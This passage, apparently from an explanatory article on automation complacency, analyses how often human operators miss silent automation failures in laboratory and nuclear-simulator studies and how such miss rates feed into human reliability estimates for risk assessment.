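| Skitka, first experiment | Steering, gauges, map | 6 of 100 events unannounced | 6 | 40 | 41% | 3% |
| Skitka, follow-up | Steering, gauges, map | As above | 6 | 144 | 31% | – |
| Bowden and colleagues, 2025, highlighter only | Air traffic conflicts | One failure | 1 | 48 | At least 50% | – |
| Bahner and colleagues, warned only | Plant, light side tasks | First silent failure, then second | 2 | 10, then 9 | 80%, then 22% | – |
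| Bahner and colleagues, failures in training | Plant, light side tasks | First silent failure, then second | 2 | 11 | 18% both times | – |

### How large are the effects?

In the 1993 experiment, the miss rate under constant reliability was 3.7 times the rate under variable reliability (0.67 divided by 0.18). The odds ratio, which compares the odds of missing a failure in the two groups, is larger:

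$$\frac{0.67/0.33}{0.18/0.82}\approx 9.$$

Both figures are imprecise. If two outcomes from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 7.6, and the odds ratio from about 3 to 27.

The choice between the two measures matters when applying the effect to another task. Multiplying a miss rate of 30 per cent by 3.7 gives an impossible 111 per cent, whereas multiplying the odds by 9 gives a miss rate of about 80 per cent.

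A difference in percentage points summarises the effect of competing work better than a ratio does, because people who had only the gauges to watch missed almost nothing, and a small change in their miss rate changes the ratio greatly. If they missed 3 per cent, adding steering and fuel management multiplied the miss rate under constant reliability by 22. If they missed 1 per cent, it multiplied the rate by 67. The difference is 64 percentage points in the first case and 66 in the second.

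### The operator and the computer together

If the automation has reliability $r$, the share of all malfunctions that neither the automation nor the operator handles is $1-r$ times the miss rate. The table gives this share for the 1993 experiment, calculated with the pooled miss rate of 67 per cent for both constant-reliability levels because Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

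| | Left to the operator | Miss rate | Handled by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 12.5% | 67% | 8% |
| Constant, 56.25% | 43.75% | 67% | 29% |
| Variable, 71.9% on average | 28.1% | 18% | 5% |
| Manual control | 100% | About 7–30% | About 7–30% |

Manual miss rates range widely because the groups differed. The eight students in the first navy report missed about 7 per cent of malfunctions by hand, and the eight pilots in a later navy experiment missed about 30 per cent. Even the less reliable automation did no harm compared with the pilots' manual rate, but even the more reliable automation was no improvement on the students' rate.

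The 29 per cent figure depends on the pooled miss rate, which is in doubt because the constant-low participants in the Toronto replication did about as well as the variable groups. If operators of automation with 56.25 per cent reliability missed only 18 per cent of its failures, 8 per cent of malfunctions would go unattended, the same as with 87.5 per cent reliability. The more reliable automation leaves the operator 3.5 times fewer malfunctions, but the operator would miss 3.7 times as large a share of them, cancelling the improvement.

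That cancellation cannot continue as reliability rises, because the miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Raising reliability from 87.5 to 99.9 per cent cuts the malfunctions left to the operator by a factor of 125. Even if the operator stopped looking altogether, the miss rate would rise only from 67 to 100 per cent, a factor of 1.5.

### When does automation make things worse?

If $b$ is the miss rate by hand and $m$ the miss rate after an automation failure, automation reduces the number of unattended malfunctions only if $(1-r)m<b$, or

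$$r>1-\frac{b}{m}.$$

With $m$ at 67 per cent, the automation has to handle at least 90 per cent of malfunctions to help someone who misses 7 per cent by hand, and at least 55 per cent to help someone who misses 30 per cent. An operator who never monitors the automation does no worse than by hand if $r$ is above $1-b$, which is 93 per cent for the more accurate person. Automation in service usually handles a much larger share than that, so fewer faults can go unattended overall even when operators miss a high proportion of the automation's failures.

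This arithmetic can fail, for example because it leaves out periods when the automation is completely out of action, as it was for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment. When Parasuraman and colleagues scored the operator and computer as one system, the variable group's advantage was greatest during those 20 minutes. They suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had previously been 99 to 100 per cent reliable.

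Even rare outages can account for most unattended malfunctions. As a made-up example, suppose the automation handles 99.9 per cent of malfunctions when it is running but is down 1 per cent of the time, and the operator misses half of the malfunctions during an outage. About 0.57 per cent of all malfunctions would go unattended, nearly nine-tenths of them during outages. The reliability figure for normal running would then be a poor measure of the risk.

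The simple product also assumes that nothing goes wrong when the automation works. This is true of the gauge task, where the computer corrects the fault itself, but not of aids that only alert a person. For those, the share of faults that end badly is

$$r\,m_1+(1-r)\,m,$$

where $m_1$ is the operator's error rate when the aid is right. In Skitka's first experiment, participants with the aid responded wrongly to about 5 of the 88 ordinary events and missed 2.4 of the 6 unannounced ones. The scoring was stricter for the ordinary events, but they evidently contributed a good share of the errors.

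An aid can also change how people treat the evidence. In a case study discussed in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on others. Not all of these effects could be attributed to complacency. The paper proposes that a reader who would normally recall a patient with a borderline X-ray may not do so if the software has not marked it. False prompts also take time to dismiss, which can cut short the search for other signs. A more sensitive tool usually produces more false prompts, so increasing its detection rate could make its users miss more.

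Finally, the operator's miss rate has to apply to the faults that the automation fails on. In the gauge experiments, a script determined which malfunctions the computer would miss, and there is no sign that these were the hard ones. Real automation fails for reasons that may also affect the operator. If a faulty sensor feeds both the alarm and the operator's display, the operator may have nothing to notice, and a miss rate from the gauge task would be far too low. Alberdi and colleagues argue that a computer and its user have to be assessed as one system for reliability and safety, and this example shows how separate figures for each can mislead.

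### Turning a miss rate into a human error probability

Engineers assessing the risk of a nuclear plant use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely operators are to fail at each important task, a figure called the human error probability. If the analyst treats the automation's failure and the operator's miss as two successive events, this probability should be the miss rate, such as 67 per cent. Using the 8 per cent from the combined calculation would count the automation's reliability twice and make the risk look about eight times smaller than it is.

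The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a method for such estimates, called IDHEAS-ECA. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, describe the data behind it and give the formula

$$P=P_{\text{base}}\left(1+\sum_i(w_i-1)\right)\frac{1}{R}.$$

Here $P_{\text{base}}$ is the error probability for a kind of mental task, such as detecting a signal. Each weight $w_i$ is the factor by which a condition, such as noise or multitasking, raises that probability. $R$ allows for the chance that someone recovers from the error, and is 1 by default.

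An analyst could derive a weight for automation by dividing the miss rate with automation by the rate without it. Skitka's first experiment gives a weight of about 14, and Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment gives 1.25. With a base probability of 1 per cent and no other conditions, the estimated miss probability would be about 14 per cent or 1.25 per cent. Xing and colleagues put the effect of cold at 1.1 to 2 for ordinary low temperatures and up to 3 to 5 for extreme ones. Depending on which automation experiment the analyst used, the weight for automation would be one of the largest or one of the smallest.

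The gap exists because the radar students had no other task. A weight for automation alone therefore makes little sense. The formula adds the effects of separate conditions, but automation and competing work seem to cause most of their harm when they occur together.

The same method separates errors caused by too little time from errors in noticing or thinking. Xing and colleagues estimate the time component from the error rate without the condition of interest, and subtract it from the rate with that condition. This subtraction leaves at least 38 of Skitka's 41 percentage points as failures to notice. But it is valid only if automation does not slow people down, and it may well. The radar students with the computer took twice as long as the others to find its first failure, so some of Skitka's misses could have been late responses.

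The complacency figures are unusually high compared with other entries in the data collection. In simulated ship control with two tasks at once, operators failed to detect 1.4 per cent of collision targets under normal conditions and 10.6 per cent in emergencies. Reactor operators in training simulators performed unsatisfactorily in 8 of 69 diagnoses of anomalous situations, or 12 per cent. Experts estimated the chance of failing to attend to an unfamiliar source of information at 0.4 per cent. None of these figures is specific to faults that trusted automation has failed to report, so an analyst who used one for that purpose could greatly underestimate the chance of a miss.

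Xing and colleagues rank laboratory experiments above expert judgement, but below data from nuclear plants and their simulators and operational data from other industries. They would let an analyst assessing a well-trained control-room crew leave out experiments on college students if there are data from reactor operators. Otherwise, they consider data from other fields better than none. Plants rarely stage silent failures of their alarms, so on this view the miss rates in the table are useful, but mainly as a check on estimates from other sources.

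### From students to plant crews

Most participants were students or other adults with no professional experience of the task. The navy pilots missed fewer failures than the non-pilots, so experience may help, but there were only eight pilots. They also still missed far more failures than people who had only the gauges to watch.

Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, analysed start-ups on a simplified reactor simulator by 20 licensed operators and 20 students. In some runs the participants moved the control rods by hand, and in others they set a target and the automatic control raised the reactivity. Overall, errors were 2.65 times as likely on automated tasks as on manual ones. The ratio was 4.12 for students and 1.68 for operators, but the operators' result was not statistically significant.

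These errors were in the participants' own steps, so they are not misses of automation failures, but the explanation is similar. Participants had to keep the core temperature below 399°C to avoid shutting the reactor down, and many students stopped monitoring it while the automatic control was running. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may remove the problem. The evidence for this is weak, since the overall and student results met only a 90 per cent confidence level and the operators' result was also in the direction of more errors. The underlying correlations were also very small, at 0.09 for students and 0.04 for operators.

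Researchers testing AI support face the same shortage of professionals. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge how urgently patients needed care. With 12 nurses, each one who misses a given emergency adds about 8 percentage points to the group's miss rate. The researchers want hospitals and similar organisations to test people and algorithms together, including cases where the algorithm performs well, moderately and poorly. The miss rate would come from the cases where it performs poorly.

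Plant operators also work in crews, whereas most of the experiments in the table tested people working alone. Park and colleagues report that crews of licensed Korean operators in full-scale simulators failed to correct 44 per cent of their own errors in gathering information and 87 per cent of their errors in carrying out actions. If a crew corrected missed silent failures as often as other errors in gathering information, a 67 per cent miss rate would fall to about 30 per cent.

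That is probably too optimistic. In the simplified simulators, people who had not recognised their error corrected it mostly when a later step in the procedure returned them to the same task or a related one. A silent failure may not trigger any procedure, and a colleague looking at the same display has no more reason to suspect a fault. Skitka's pairs did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events than people working alone.

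### One person's misses are not independent

Few participants may have a miss rate close to the average. The scores in Skitka's follow-up implied a correlation of about 0.3 between two outcomes from the same person or pair. If individual miss rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption for such data, about 31 per cent of participants would miss none of the six events and 11 per cent would miss at least five. If everyone had the average miss rate, also 31 per cent, only 11 per cent would miss none and hardly anyone would miss five or more.

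This matters when a risk assessment includes two failures in a row. At a miss rate of 18 per cent, an operator would miss both 3 per cent of the time if the misses were independent. If the misses had a correlation of 0.3, the operator would miss both nearly 8 per cent of the time, because an operator who missed the first failure would have a 43 per cent chance of missing the next. Under guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts first decide whether two human failures are independent, completely dependent or something in between. For cases in between, they can adjust the conditions assumed for the later failure.

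The adjustment can also be downwards. Bahner and colleagues' warned-only group did much better at the second silent failure than at the first, perhaps because some had discovered the first fault late. If so, whether a first miss makes a second more or less likely depends on whether the operator finds out about it.

### Short deadlines, low stakes and frequent failures

Gauge participants had only ten seconds to respond, and many plant faults allow minutes. Suppose participants glanced at the gauges at random moments and noticed every fault they looked at. A 67 per cent miss rate with a 10-second window would then become

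$$0.67^{3}\approx 30\%$$

with a 30-second window, and 9 per cent with a minute. This is the most favourable case. If some people look at a fault without registering it, or have learned not to respond, extra time helps them less. Bahner and colleagues' students had until a reading left its outer limits, and 80 per cent of the warned-only group still missed the first silent failure.

The stakes were also low, since Bahner and colleagues paid each student €40 for completing the experiment and a missed leak harmed nobody. Operators of a real plant have much stronger reasons to check. But unlike the students, they also have years of experience with alarms that work, which may make them check less. We cannot tell from the experiments which influence is stronger.

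Failures in the table came at least once an hour, except in a few experiments that had short sessions and only one failure. Nobody can measure the miss rate for equipment that fails once in decades by waiting for it to fail. For such equipment, an analyst loses little by assuming that the operator will miss the failure. Raising the assumed miss rate from 67 to 100 per cent increases the estimated risk by half, whereas assuming a miss rate of 1 per cent would divide it by 67. The experiments don't support so low a rate for a busy operator whose automation has so far worked perfectly.

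### A range for each situation

The measured rates are easier to defend as ranges for particular conditions than as one overall average. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest reported average, and doesn't include the margin of error on those averages.

| Situation | Miss rates found |
|---|---|
| The automated task is the only work | Close to 0–12.5% |
| Other work, and variable reliability or earlier experience of silent failures | 18–22% |
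| Other work, shortly after a period of manual control | About 40–43% |
| Other work, and constant or near-perfect automation | 31–80% |

The range in the last row is wide because it mixes easy and difficult displays, deadlines from ten seconds to several minutes, and both first and later failures. Even so, it does not overlap with the range in the first row. A single average of 40 per cent, for example, would be several times too high for someone watching only one display and half the rate found at the first silent failure in the plant.

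An average is especially misleading if the automation tends to fail when the operator is busy. Suppose an operator misses 67 per cent of failures when busy and 3 per cent when not, and is busy half the time. The miss rate averaged over time is 35 per cent. But if 90 per cent of failures happen during busy periods, perhaps because the same disturbance causes both the failure and the extra work, the operator will miss 61 per cent of them. The analyst needs the miss rate for the conditions in which failures occur and an estimate of how often failures and those conditions coincide.
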